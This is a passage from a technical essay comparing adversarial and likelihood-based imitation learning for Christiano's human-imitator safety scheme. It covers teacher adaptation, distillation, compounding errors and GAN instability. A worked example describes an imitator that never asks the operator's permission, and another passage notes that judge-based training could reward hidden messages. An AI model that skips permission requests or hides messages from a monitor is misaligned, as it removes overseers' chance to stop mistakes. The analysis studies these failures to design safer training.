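Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, changed the teacher instead. In their Frozen Lake task, each move costs 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20 and stepping on weak ice costs 100. The teacher can see the weak ice and walks safely across. The student cannot see it but copies the crossing anyway, when it should go round the lake. Their algorithm, A2D, repeats three steps:

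1. Let the student act, with help from the teacher at first, and record what happens.
2. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher so that a student who copies it will earn more.
3. Train the student to copy the adjusted teacher.

The teacher ends up recommending the longer route even though it has information about where the ice is weak. The same method worked in Tiger Door, where the student has to press a button to reveal where the danger is.

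Warrington and colleagues also simulated a road on which, in half the trials, a child runs out from behind a parked truck. The teacher knows in advance whether there is a child and drives at the speed limit when there isn't one. The student sees only the road, so it copies the teacher's usual speed without the knowledge that made it safe, and brakes too late. When trained with A2D, the student learned more slowly but avoided collisions. Warrington and colleagues add that even a slight mismatch between student and teacher can make the student's reward arbitrarily low.

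*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) builds the student's limits into the teacher's reward. At each step, the teacher receives the task reward minus the KL divergence between its action distribution and the student's, so it learns to avoid situations in which the student would act differently. A further training term pulls the teacher's action distribution directly towards the student's. Rendering the student's camera image at every step would be slow, so an extra network uses the teacher's existing data to predict what the student would do.

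In a maze where the student could not tell lava from the path, the teacher learned to walk around the outside, and the student then reached the goal in every test. When flying a simulated drone, the teacher learned to face the way it was going, which kept obstacles in view of the student's camera. When opening a drawer with a robot arm, it learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

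| Task and measure | Original teacher | Student copying it | Student copying an adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, average reward (Warrington and colleagues) | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door, average reward (Warrington and colleagues) | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Drone flight, success rate (Messikommer and colleagues) | over 98% | 38% | 46% |
| Drawer opening, success rate (Messikommer and colleagues) | 100% | 61% | 88% |

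The gains in the first two tasks are large, but Warrington and colleagues chose those tasks because ordinary imitation fails in them. The drone result is weak evidence because it comes from three training runs per method, and the results without adaptation varied by more than the 8-point gain. Adaptation also added only a small part of the improvement over plain behavioural cloning, which succeeded 5% of the time. Most of the improvement came from a training setup in which teacher and student share the part of the network that chooses actions. For the drawer task, the text by Messikommer and colleagues reports a success rate of up to 77% and a gain of 17%, both lower than the figures in their results table.

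Adaptation lowered the teacher's score in Frozen Lake, but the student could never have earned more than 4 there. With the drawer, the adapted teacher earned a higher return than the original, perhaps because it learned a sturdier grip that did not need repeated attempts. So a demonstrator can become easier to copy without necessarily getting worse at the task. In both studies, though, the task's reward kept the teacher doing the task while it adapted, whereas Christiano's scheme relies on the human's judgment for that.

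### People who demonstrate with a restricted view

Human demonstrators can also become easier to learn from. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. In some sessions, the researchers hid the hole's shape from the person but kept the full camera images in the training data. These demonstrators had to search for the right angle and took 1.2 to 2.8 times as many steps, depending on the shape.

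The robot learned this searching behaviour and coped far better with new shapes than a robot that had copied people with a full view. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, it inserted a plus-shaped peg in 100% of attempts and an elliptical one in 96%, compared with 20% and 17% for the other robot. The advantage did not come only from longer demonstrations. In a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues roughly doubled the number of ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps in the searching ones, and the player trained on them still did poorly on new mazes.

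They also added random noise to the demonstrators' images. Moderate noise helped the robot with new shapes, though less than hiding the hole did. With the heaviest noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's results fell sharply.

The demonstrators did not study the robot or try to resemble it. The researchers decided what to hide, and they note that each kind of task may need a different restriction. An operator in Christiano's game would have a harder problem, because they would have to discover a useful change from the distinguisher's guesses.

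### Language models as teachers and students

A student language model may see everything its teacher sees and still be unable to reason the same way. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions written by a larger one, a form of likelihood training called distillation. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students this way on 7,500 maths problems and measured each student's average score on five maths tests.

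A student with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored 34.2 after training on short solutions and 27.0 after training on long, reflective ones. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 59.3 after training on the short solutions and 73.0 after training on the long ones. Teacher size also mattered, but only the very smallest students did better with a small teacher. For a 3-billion-parameter student, mixing one part long solutions with four parts short worked better than using either alone. Li and colleagues found that training on solutions from strong teachers mainly changed how readily the student used stylistic words such as "wait" and "but".

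*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the comparison and added the students' scores before training. Most of the students had scored higher before training, so the original experiment had largely measured which teacher's solutions did less harm. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage.

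Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions. When the teachers differed in size, small students still learned more from the weaker one in 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped, but this happened in only 2 of 10 when the teachers differed in the length of their solutions. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. An operator who leaves out hard cases to be easier to imitate could therefore lose more than they gain.

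Rewriting a solution can make it easier to learn while keeping the strong teacher's answer. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes the reasoning and the teacher intervenes only where needed to keep it consistent with an expert's solution. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) starts from the student's own attempts and refines them. Across four students, training on the refined attempts gave better results on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence than training on the answers alone or on the unrefined attempts.

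Other researchers train the teacher to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives teachers both a problem and its solution, and rewards them based on how well a student follows their explanation. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher continues the student's half-finished reasoning and is rewarded for reaching the right answer. Choosing a teacher that already suits the student takes less compute. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate reword the same problems and picks the one whose wording is most predictable to the student.

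*TraceForge* (2026) comes closest to Christiano's game. A critic learns to distinguish reasoning written by models in the student's family from reasoning written by a generator. Given a stronger teacher's answer, the generator learns to write reasoning that the critic accepts as the family's own. Its role is much like the operator's, since the answer stays fixed while the reasoning comes to resemble the learner's. But the generator is a model rather than a person, and the student just learns from the finished text.

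None of these studies had a human operator play against a distinguisher. Zisselman and colleagues used human demonstrators but no distinguisher, and the critic in TraceForge works without a human. The experiments show that adapting a demonstrator can help, but they did not test whether a person could adapt using a distinguisher's feedback.

### The costs of being easy to copy

The most obvious drawback is the human time required. Warrington and colleagues could let their teachers adapt over hundreds of thousands of simulated steps, which no person could match. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano called his procedure "quite labor-intensive", and operators may have to repeat the work, because demonstrations fitted to one machine may hold back the next. In experiments by Li and colleagues, short solutions suited small students, but the largest Qwen student scored almost 14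 points lower with them than with long ones. An operator who had learned to avoid stars would likewise need to notice when a newer imitator could reach them.

An operator who hides telltale signs leaves the distinguisher with less evidence. Suppose an accountant always shows their working, and the machine cannot produce convincing working. The accountant makes a mistake in 2% of reports and the machine in 12%. The distinguisher can identify every report by its working, so the machine gets the same low reward whether its figures are right or wrong. If the accountant leaves the working out, the reports differ only in their error rates. A distinguisher that can recognise errors will then guess correctly 55% of the time, and the machine can increase its reward by making fewer mistakes.

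But the distinguisher may have needed the working to find the errors. Without it, the distinguisher may do no better than chance, and the machine would pass with six times the accountant's error rate. Something similar can happen when a model writes out reasoning while it can see an expert's solution. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* reports that such reasoning contains fewer self-corrections, because the model can skip its usual checking. A student trained on it has fewer examples of checking to learn from.

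Christiano's safeguard is that the operator must always do the task. This protects the accountant's working only if they regard it as part of the task, not as a habit they can drop.

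## The rival view that likelihood training is enough

Defenders of likelihood training argue that it already serves the same goal as adversarial imitation, at least when the imitator can compute how probable the human's behaviour was. It needs only a record of what the human did, whereas adversarial imitation needs a second model, repeated retraining and, in Christiano's version, a patient human.

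### Scoring the human's answer instead of the machine's

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the two approaches on one task. A human answers questions with text, and a machine must learn from examples to answer new questions as the human would.

Suppose the questions are Sudoku puzzles, which the human always solves and the imitator cannot. A distinguisher can check whether each row, column and box contains every digit once, so it catches the imitator every time. The designers also learn from this that the imitator is failing in absolute terms, not just doing a little worse than some other model.

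Arbital calls the alternative retrodiction. The imitator outputs a representation of a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the log of the probability that this distribution gave to the human's actual answer. The name refers to hindsight, because someone must be able to show, after the human has answered, that the answer had a high probability. Ordinary likelihood training of a language model is a simple case, because the model can compute that probability directly.

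Retrodiction makes absolute failure harder to see. If a puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator guesses every digit at random, the human's solution gets a log probability of about −110. Someone who knows that the puzzle has one solution and that the human always finds it can work out that a perfect imitator would score 0. For an essay, nobody knows what a perfect imitator would score. The average score falls short of zero by the human's unpredictability plus the forward KL divergence, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. A score of −110 could mean that the imitator is poor or that the human could easily have written many other things.

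Likelihood training scores the imitator on the probability it assigns to the human's answer, not on answers it writes itself, so training cannot reward it for hiding messages that a judge would miss.

The larger worry is that the probability may be too hard to compute at all. If a human's behaviour is easy to imitate, an imitator can get a good score from a distinguisher by imitating it. Arbital points out that retrodiction has no matching guarantee. Suppose the human picks two large prime numbers at random and writes down only their product. A machine can easily do the same. But to show that it gave the right probability to a particular number, it would have to establish that the number is such a product. In practice that means factoring the number, which is much harder than multiplying two primes.

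### What each objective penalises

Likelihood training penalises an imitator most heavily for leaving out something the human does. If the human does something once in the training data and the imitator gives it zero probability, the score is minus infinity. The penalty for doing things the human would never do is much milder, because the imitator loses only the probability it could have given to real human behaviour. An imitator that copies the human perfectly 99% of the time and produces nonsense the other 1% loses only about 0.01 (−log 0.99).

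With a distinguisher, the imitator's reward depends on what it produces, and any nonsense the distinguisher recognises earns the lowest possible reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats human and imitator symmetrically, so in principle it also penalises leaving out things that humans do. But training can reinforce a missing behaviour only if the imitator happens to try it, which is one reason these systems are prone to mode collapse.

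*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) used this difference to argue for adversarial training. Text models of the time often produced a seemingly random string of symbols after an unlikely beginning. The usual explanation was that they had trained only on beginnings written by people and then had to continue their own. A popular remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some words of the training text with the model's own choices. Huszár showed that this can teach the model to ignore those words. If the first word comes from the model and the second still comes from the human's sentence, the two are unrelated, so the first is no help in predicting the second. In the extreme case, the model learns which words are common at each position but nothing about how they go together.

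Huszár thought the deeper problem was that models are trained one way and judged another. People judge a model by whether each output they read seems plausible, so they notice nonsense but not what the model never produces. Huszár modelled their judgement as the average of log p(x) over the model's own outputs, where p(x) is the probability that a human would produce x. A model could maximise this average by always producing the most likely sentence. Adding a reward for variety turns the objective into reverse KL, the direction that penalises nonsense.

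Reverse KL is impractical to minimise directly, because the designer has examples of human behaviour but no formula for p(x). A distinguisher removes the need for a formula by estimating the ratio of p to q from samples. Huszár showed that the adversarial objective lies between the two directions of KL, and that changing the mix of human and machine samples moves it towards one or the other. With an equal mix and a model too simple to fit the data, it behaves more like reverse KL. He concluded that adversarial training was the best choice for producing realistic samples, but warned that it was inefficient for high-dimensional data and that nobody yet knew how to apply it to text.

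### Turning a distinguisher into a better likelihood

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (2022), replied that the conflict between the two objectives comes mostly from using models that are too weak. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) For example, suppose a model of people's ages makes every age from 0 to m equally likely. Likelihood training sets m to the age of the oldest person alive, 119 when they wrote, since any lower value gives that person zero probability. The model then puts about 17% of the population at 100 or over, which is obviously wrong. A distinguisher would push m down. They showed that the two objectives agree when the models and the distinguishers are similar in power.

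Their argument turns any distinguisher that beats chance into an imitator with a better likelihood. Let f(x) be the distinguisher's output, between 0 and 1, with higher values now meaning "machine". Its advantage a is the average of f over the imitator's outputs minus the average over the human's examples. The new imitator gives less probability to whatever looks suspicious:

q′(x) = q(x) × e^(−a f(x)) / Z

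Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proved that the average log probability of the human's examples is at least a²/2 higher under q′ than under q.

When the human does A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the imitator does each half the time, a distinguisher that outputs 1 on B and 0 on A has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The formula lowers the imitator's probability of B from 50% to 42.6%. Giving B less weight reduces the average log probability of the human's actions by 0.060, because the human sometimes does B too, but rescaling all the probabilities raises it by 0.139. The net improvement of 0.079 is more than the guaranteed 0.045. Repeating the step with a fresh distinguisher each time moves the imitator's probability of B closer to 20%.

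They also proved a converse. If another model has a better likelihood than the imitator, and the two models' probabilities never differ by more than a fixed factor, comparing those probabilities gives a distinguisher that beats chance.

The connection is even closer for the many models whose log probabilities are weighted sums of features, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. In these models, the slope of forward KL with respect to each weight equals the advantage of a distinguisher that looks only at that weight's feature. For example, suppose a very simple language model draws each word independently. A distinguisher might detect that the word "the" is too rare in the model's text, and training would then make it more common. If this process converged, the model would have the same word frequencies that a programmer could get by counting the words in the human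 text.

For whole texts, Z is a sum over every possible text, too many for any computer to add up. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore used a distinguisher that works one word at a time. It is given the beginning of a human text and classifies the next word as coming from the human or the model, so Z is a sum over only the vocabulary. Each round improves the likelihood by a minimum amount until the distinguisher's advantage falls below a chosen threshold, so the process must stop. They tested the step on SeqGAN, a text generator trained against a distinguisher, and the likelihood improved by at least the minimum in the proof.

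Alvarez-Melis and colleagues concluded that a developer who can still tell a language model's outputs from its training data could build a larger network with a better likelihood, so they might as well train a larger model by likelihood from the start. This argument requires that the developer can compute the model's probabilities. The researchers did not claim that likelihood training is always better, and they noted that a better likelihood does not always mean outputs that look better to people.

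### Why a judge may help without adding information

The direct route often works less well than the indirect one, though it should work at least as well if both lead to the same result. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studying language models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers. In the direct, or offline, approach, the model learns straight from the pairs. In the online approach, a reward model first learns to predict the preferences, and the language model then writes new answers and learns from the reward model's ratings. A reward model is like a distinguisher, except that it separates better answers from worse ones instead of human from machine.

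The reward model learns from the same pairs, so it can add no information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two approaches have the same best solution if optimisation is perfect and the two models can represent equivalent functions. They proved a similar result for SPIN, a method closer to adversarial imitation, in which a language model learns to favour human answers over its own. In a linear version of SPIN, the average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning. The extra term lowers the probability of whatever the model writes, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so these changes cancel on average.

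In experiments, though, the online approach did better. Swamy and colleagues used both approaches to train Pythia language models to summarise posts, with the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. The online models wrote better summaries according to GPT-4o, and also scored better on the likelihood-based objective that both approaches were meant to optimise. Nearly tripling the model-written training data made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make the optimisation easier.

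The explanation their tests did not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the language model. Learning a simple reward model first limits the search to language models that are best according to some simple reward model, while the offline approach searches through all language models.

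Sudoku shows why this could favour a distinguisher, which has to learn only a short rule about rows, columns and boxes, while an imitator has to learn how to find a solution. The human's answers may contain enough information to learn both, but the rule could take far fewer examples. The evidence is indirect because the reward models in these experiments learned from preferences and stayed fixed while the language models trained.

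### Errors that build up over a long task

The word-by-word argument also leaves out what happens after the model's own mistakes, because its distinguisher always starts from a text that the human began. An imitator with a 1% chance of writing nonsense at each word gives a distinguisher that judges one word at a time an advantage of only 0.01, which could easily fall below the threshold for stopping. But 63% of the imitator's 100-word passages contain some nonsense, and a distinguisher that reads whole passages would be right 82% of the time.

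The problem is worse if one mistake leads to others. Suppose a cloned driver has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and can never recover from one. It spends about 5 steps off course on average in a 100-step task, and about 19 in a 200-step task. If loss is the number of steps off course, doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. This illustrates the classic quadratic bound for behavioural cloning, in which the loss can grow as εH² for an error rate of ε per step over H steps.

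Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that likelihood training can often avoid this. They compared whole runs instead of single steps. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, both are in situations that the expert reaches, and the training data cover those. So it is enough to make any disagreement during a run unlikely. Likelihood training does this because the log probabilities of a run's actions add up, which means that it fits the distribution of whole runs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, their bound is

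expected loss ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

The bound assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. It also avoids quadratic growth only if all steps share one set of parameters, as in a language model, rather than each having its own. Quadratic growth can return if the expert acts partly at random, and Foster and colleagues proved that letting the learner ask the expert for advice doesn't generally remove it in that case.

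In the experiments, the loss did not grow significantly with task length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. The experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was always possible. That is not assured when the demonstrator is human.

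These results also don't show that cloning matches adversarial imitation in practice. Foster and colleagues compared cloning mainly with methods in which the expert advises the learner on situations it has reached. GAIL uses no such advice, but its learner practises in the environment, and they acknowledged separate work in which such practice reduces the effect of task length. Their bound is also weak when there are few demonstrations, so it is compatible with GAIL's good results in that setting.

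A recent test shows that extra data may not be enough. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) used likelihood training to teach a small network a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. After training on 80,000 steps of human play, the network tracked the ball but drifted to the walls, where the humans rarely went. When it was trained on synthetic demonstrations, increasing the data from 80,000 steps to 5 million made its play look more skilful but left it roughly as far behind the expert in goals. The network had only two layers of 64 units, so it may have been too small to represent the expert.

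The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says failures like this should be traced to causes such as missing data and changed conditions, not to supervised learning itself. One remedy that needs no distinguisher is to have the human correct the machine in the situations it reaches. But careful fitting of recorded demonstrations has limits. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

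### When the imitator cannot match the human

The guarantee for likelihood training does not hold when the imitator cannot do what the human does, which is also the case that worried Christiano. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner whose family of models does not include the human's behaviour. Even with unlimited data, likelihood training may not find the best model in the family. The model it does find can be further from the human than the best model by a factor that grows with the length of the text, as measured by squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

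They proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each word faces this problem in the worst case. In their example, the best model's distribution differs from the human's by a tiny amount that halves with every extra word. This is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

A method called the ρ-estimator avoids the problem by comparing each candidate model with its strongest rival on whole sequences and choosing the candidate that does best. Rohatgi and colleagues noted its similarity to GAIL, which also looks for the policy that does best against the strongest opponent. Unlike GAIL, the ρ-estimator needs no interaction with the environment, but its search is impractical for large models. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can approach the same guarantee, even for a simple class of language models.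 Adversarial training therefore cannot be an efficient and general way to reach it either.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner that can't avoid every mistake needs to know which ones are serious, and that it can learn this only by practising in the environment, not from recorded demonstrations. A humanoid robot, for example, might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that far. The researchers therefore recommend that a learner practise from situations that a policy within its abilities would reach, as well as from those the human reached.

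Their method trains a distinguisher that scores behaviour using only a limited set of reward functions. For driving, these might measure how well a car keeps to the centre of its lane and obeys the speed limit. If the reward functions measured only whether the tower stood, Christiano's block-stacking robot would do better by stacking slowly than by failing. But someone would then have to decide in advance which differences count, which a trained distinguisher was meant to make unnecessary.

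Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, showed that practice can also reduce what a learner has to be able to represent. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert about what to do in situations the learner has reached. It then trains the learner's policy against a critic that searches for the estimate of future reward under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. The learner only has to be able to represent how much reward the expert would go on to earn after each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's full behavior. They proved that this is not enough in general for any method that uses only recorded demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, OVI's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. It outperformed a method with only the expert queries and another with only the critic, so the benefit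 came from combining the two. However, OVI requires an expert who is available to answer questions.

### Where each view holds

Likelihood training is most likely to be enough when a language model writes fairly short texts, has plenty of human examples and is large enough to imitate them well. Such a model can compute the probability of each example exactly, and it uses the same parameters to produce every word. A distinguisher might still help if good work is much easier to recognise than to produce.

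Even a language model can lose this advantage if it reasons before it answers. The human data usually contain the answer but not the reasoning behind it. To compute the answer's probability, the model would have to add up the probabilities of reaching it through every possible line of reasoning, and there are too many. It can still sample an answer easily, which is all a distinguisher needs. Arbital described this gap in retrodiction. To get around it, developers have to use an approximation or recorded human reasoning.

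On long tasks, likelihood training may be good enough if the imitator can represent the human's policy and the demonstrations cover the situations it will meet. Otherwise it needs to practise and learn from its own mistakes, which requires some way to judge them. A distinguisher can do this, but so can a human who answers questions. In many real settings, though, practising is slow or dangerous.

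Neither method is reliable when the machine cannot match the human. Likelihood training may produce a much worse model than the best one available, and an unrestricted distinguisher may reward the wrong kind of failure. The best guarantees for likelihood training therefore do not cover the AI systems with uneven abilities that Christiano had in mind. But if the operator managed to adapt their behavior so that the machine could match it, likelihood training would become more reliable too.

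## Mode collapse and unstable training

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the game ends in a perfect copy does not cover real neural networks. Their training may settle on an incomplete copy, cycle without settling, or stall. A cooperative operator can't rule out these failures by making the task easier to copy, because they can happen even when the machine can do everything the human does.

### An imitator that never asks permission

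Suppose a human assistant asks permission in 5% of cases, and the imitator copies the assistant closely except that it never asks. This is a mild case of mode collapse, since only one behaviour is missing, but the operator loses the chance to stop a mistake.

If the distinguisher sees one decision at a time, its best strategy is to guess "human" when there is a request and "machine" otherwise. This is right for 5% of the human's decisions and all of the imitator's, or 52.5% overall. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.018 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), out of a possible 0.693. Forward KL, which likelihood training minimises, is infinite. An imitator that asks twice as often as the human makes a useful comparison:

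| Measure | Never asks | Asks in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best distinguisher's accuracy | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.017 |
| Reverse KL | 0.051 | 0.021 |

The distinguisher is equally accurate against both, though one imitator is a nuisance and the other is dangerous.

A perfect distinguisher scores asking higher than going ahead. It gives a request a score of 1, because only the human makes requests, and gives going ahead a score of 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or 0.487. But the imitator can learn from this difference only if it sometimes asks. If it asks once in 10,000 decisions, a batch of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a request. Likelihood training avoids this problem because every request in the human data makes the imitator more likely to ask.

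The fault is easier to correct if the human asks only in recognisable situations, such as before deleting files, and the distinguisher can see the situation. Deleting files without asking then gets the lowest possible score, so training penalises something the imitator actually does. But the distinguisher's overall accuracy would still be 52.5%, and a developer who watched only that number might think training was almost finished. Judging several decisions together would make the fault easier to see, just as nonsense is easier to spot in whole passages than word by word.

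Image generators lose modes in a similar way. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard loss only requires the distinguisher to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary. The loss does little to make it produce every kind of image in the data.

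### Players that chase each other in circles

If the distinguisher forgets the imitator's earlier behavior, training can cycle indefinitely, for example with the imitator alternating between two faults. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which applies adversarial training to language models, reduces this cycling by training the distinguisher on a mixture of recent and older outputs. But cycling can also happen without forgetting, because each model responds to the other's current behavior.

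Suppose the human always outputs the number 0 and the imitator outputs a number θ. The distinguisher gives any number x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more human". It adjusts ψ to lower the imitator's score, while the imitator adjusts θ to raise it. If both take steps of size h at the same time, then

new θ = θ + hψ

new ψ = ψ − hθ

The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0. But when θ reaches 0, ψ is usually not 0, so the distinguisher pushes the imitator past the solution. The squared distance from the solution, θ² + ψ², grows by a factor of 1 + h² at each step. With h = 0.1, the players are 64% further from the solution after 100 steps than at the start.

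A common remedy is a gradient penalty, which penalizes the distinguisher for having a steep slope. In this example, it subtracts an extra hγψ from ψ at each step, where γ is the penalty's strength. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with γ = 1, (θ, ψ) is less than 1% of its original distance from the solution after 100 steps.

Huang and colleagues proved that without a penalty, training with their own loss can fail to converge when almost all the data sit on a single output, as they do here. With the penalty, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. This result doesn't cover the start of training, when the imitator's behavior is still far from the human's. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) lists convergence from any starting point as an unsolved problem.

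Changing the game can also help. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds a KL term to a similar game between a simulator and a critic, which ensures that the game has only one solution. This does not guarantee convergence by itself, because the game in the example above also had only one solution and the players did not reach it.

### A distinguisher that wins too easily

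The block-stacking robot that always stacked slowly had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.693 from the human, the highest possible value. If the robot cut its time from 10 seconds to 5, the divergence would still be 0.693, as long as the distinguisher could reliably tell 5 seconds from the human's 3. The robot would get no reward for this large improvement. Researchers call this problem vanishing gradients, because the slope used to train the imitator shrinks to almost zero.

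In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the problem in humanoid robots. Developers often record a person's movements, convert them to fit the robot's body and use the result as human examples. The conversion can leave feet that slide or sink into the floor. A distinguisher can learn to identify the human examples by these errors instead of by the style of the movement, and it then rejects nearly everything the robot does. The robot's rewards become so small that noise can hide the differences between them.

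Their remedy uses a second policy, the tracking expert, which learns to follow the recorded movement in a physics simulator. The distinguisher compares the learner with this expert instead of the recording, so both are subject to the same physics. The expert and the learner train at the same time, and both add some randomness to their actions.

The randomness was important. In a test with a running movement, Zhang and colleagues trained the expert in advance and varied only its noise level. Without noise, the distinguisher's scores for expert and learner started to converge but then moved far apart. The learner followed the movement most accurately at a noise level of 0.03, while at 0.1 the expert itself failed every time.

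Across 12 movements, the new method always gave the smallest gap between the distinguisher's scores for the original and the copy, but it followed the original more accurately than standard adversarial training on only 7 of them. A small gap is therefore not good evidence of a better copy.

The tracking expert plays part of the role of Christiano's operator, because it does the human's task in a way the robot can manage. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding it for resembling the learner, as Christiano wanted the operator to do. When this made up between 15% and 75% of the expert's reward, the distinguisher was no worse at telling the two apart. When it made up all of the reward, both policies failed at the movement. The test used a single running clip, and the expert and learner had the same simulated body, so the expert had little to give up. But the failure illustrates why the operator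 has to keep doing the task, since two policies rewarded only for resembling each other can converge on useless behavior.

### Collapse and lost variety in image models

The best-known evidence of instability comes from BigGAN, a family of image generators that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and found that larger batches and wider networks gave much better images but made training less stable. Models trained on batches of up to 1,024 images lasted the full million steps. With 2,048 images per batch, the model collapsed after 732,000 steps, and a model 50% wider collapsed after about 295,000. Brock and colleagues reported results from copies saved just before the collapse.

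A strong gradient penalty on the distinguisher could prevent collapse, but it made the images worse. The main measure was the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. A penalty at the usual strength lowered the score by 45%. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse lowered it by 20%.

Brock and colleagues suspected that the distinguisher was memorising the training images, so they tested it on real photographs it had never seen. It was right on more than 98% of the training images but only 50–55% of the new ones, which is close to chance. They considered this acceptable because they saw the distinguisher's job as giving the generator a useful signal, not judging new images.

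The result is odd even if the distinguisher had memorised its training images. A contributor to the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* pointed out that a distinguisher that accepted only images it remembered should have rejected nearly all the new photographs. The contributor tentatively suggested that the distinguisher's output is close to meaningless on anything unlike its training images. Another participant suggested that it learns a fuzzy region around each training image and pushes the generator out of that region, so the generator learns general patterns on its way to copying particular images. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

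Memorisation would be more serious in Christiano's scheme, where the distinguisher also blocks actions that look like the machine's. If it did as badly on new human decisions as BigGAN's distinguisher did on new photographs, it would block nearly half the actions the operator would have taken.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for lost variety with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, if a generator chooses among N equally likely images, the chance of a repeat in a sample of k is about 1 − e^(−k²/2N). An early repeat therefore suggests that N is small. Their test has three steps:

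1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Use a program to find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.

A generator trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a duplicate at least half the time in batches of 400 faces. By the formula, this corresponds to about 115,000 different faces. Arora and Zhang gave a rougher upper estimate of 400², or 160,000, which is still fewer than the training photographs. A different design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests up to a million faces. Another generator, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, produced duplicates in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and only 50 for cars.

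The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the generator was producing new faces but too few of them. The test has two weaknesses. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time will soon repeat it, even if its other images are endlessly varied, though producing one image that often would also be a fault. Arora and Zhang could not fairly compare the generator with an older kind of model trained on an approximate likelihood, because the older model's faces were too blurred for anyone to recognise duplicates.

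The test would also miss the imitator that never asks permission, because that imitator could write a million messages without repeating itself. To find a missing behaviour, someone has to either know what to look for or compare the imitator's output with the human's.

### Whether scale cures instability

By the early 2020s, most developers of large image generators had moved from GANs to other methods, especially diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. The usual explanation was that GANs were too unstable to train on large and varied data. The researcher Tom Goldstein, for example, attributed the problem to the game between the two networks, because training has to find a saddle point, where neither network can do better by changing on its own. He thought simple tricks could help but would not remove the difficulty.

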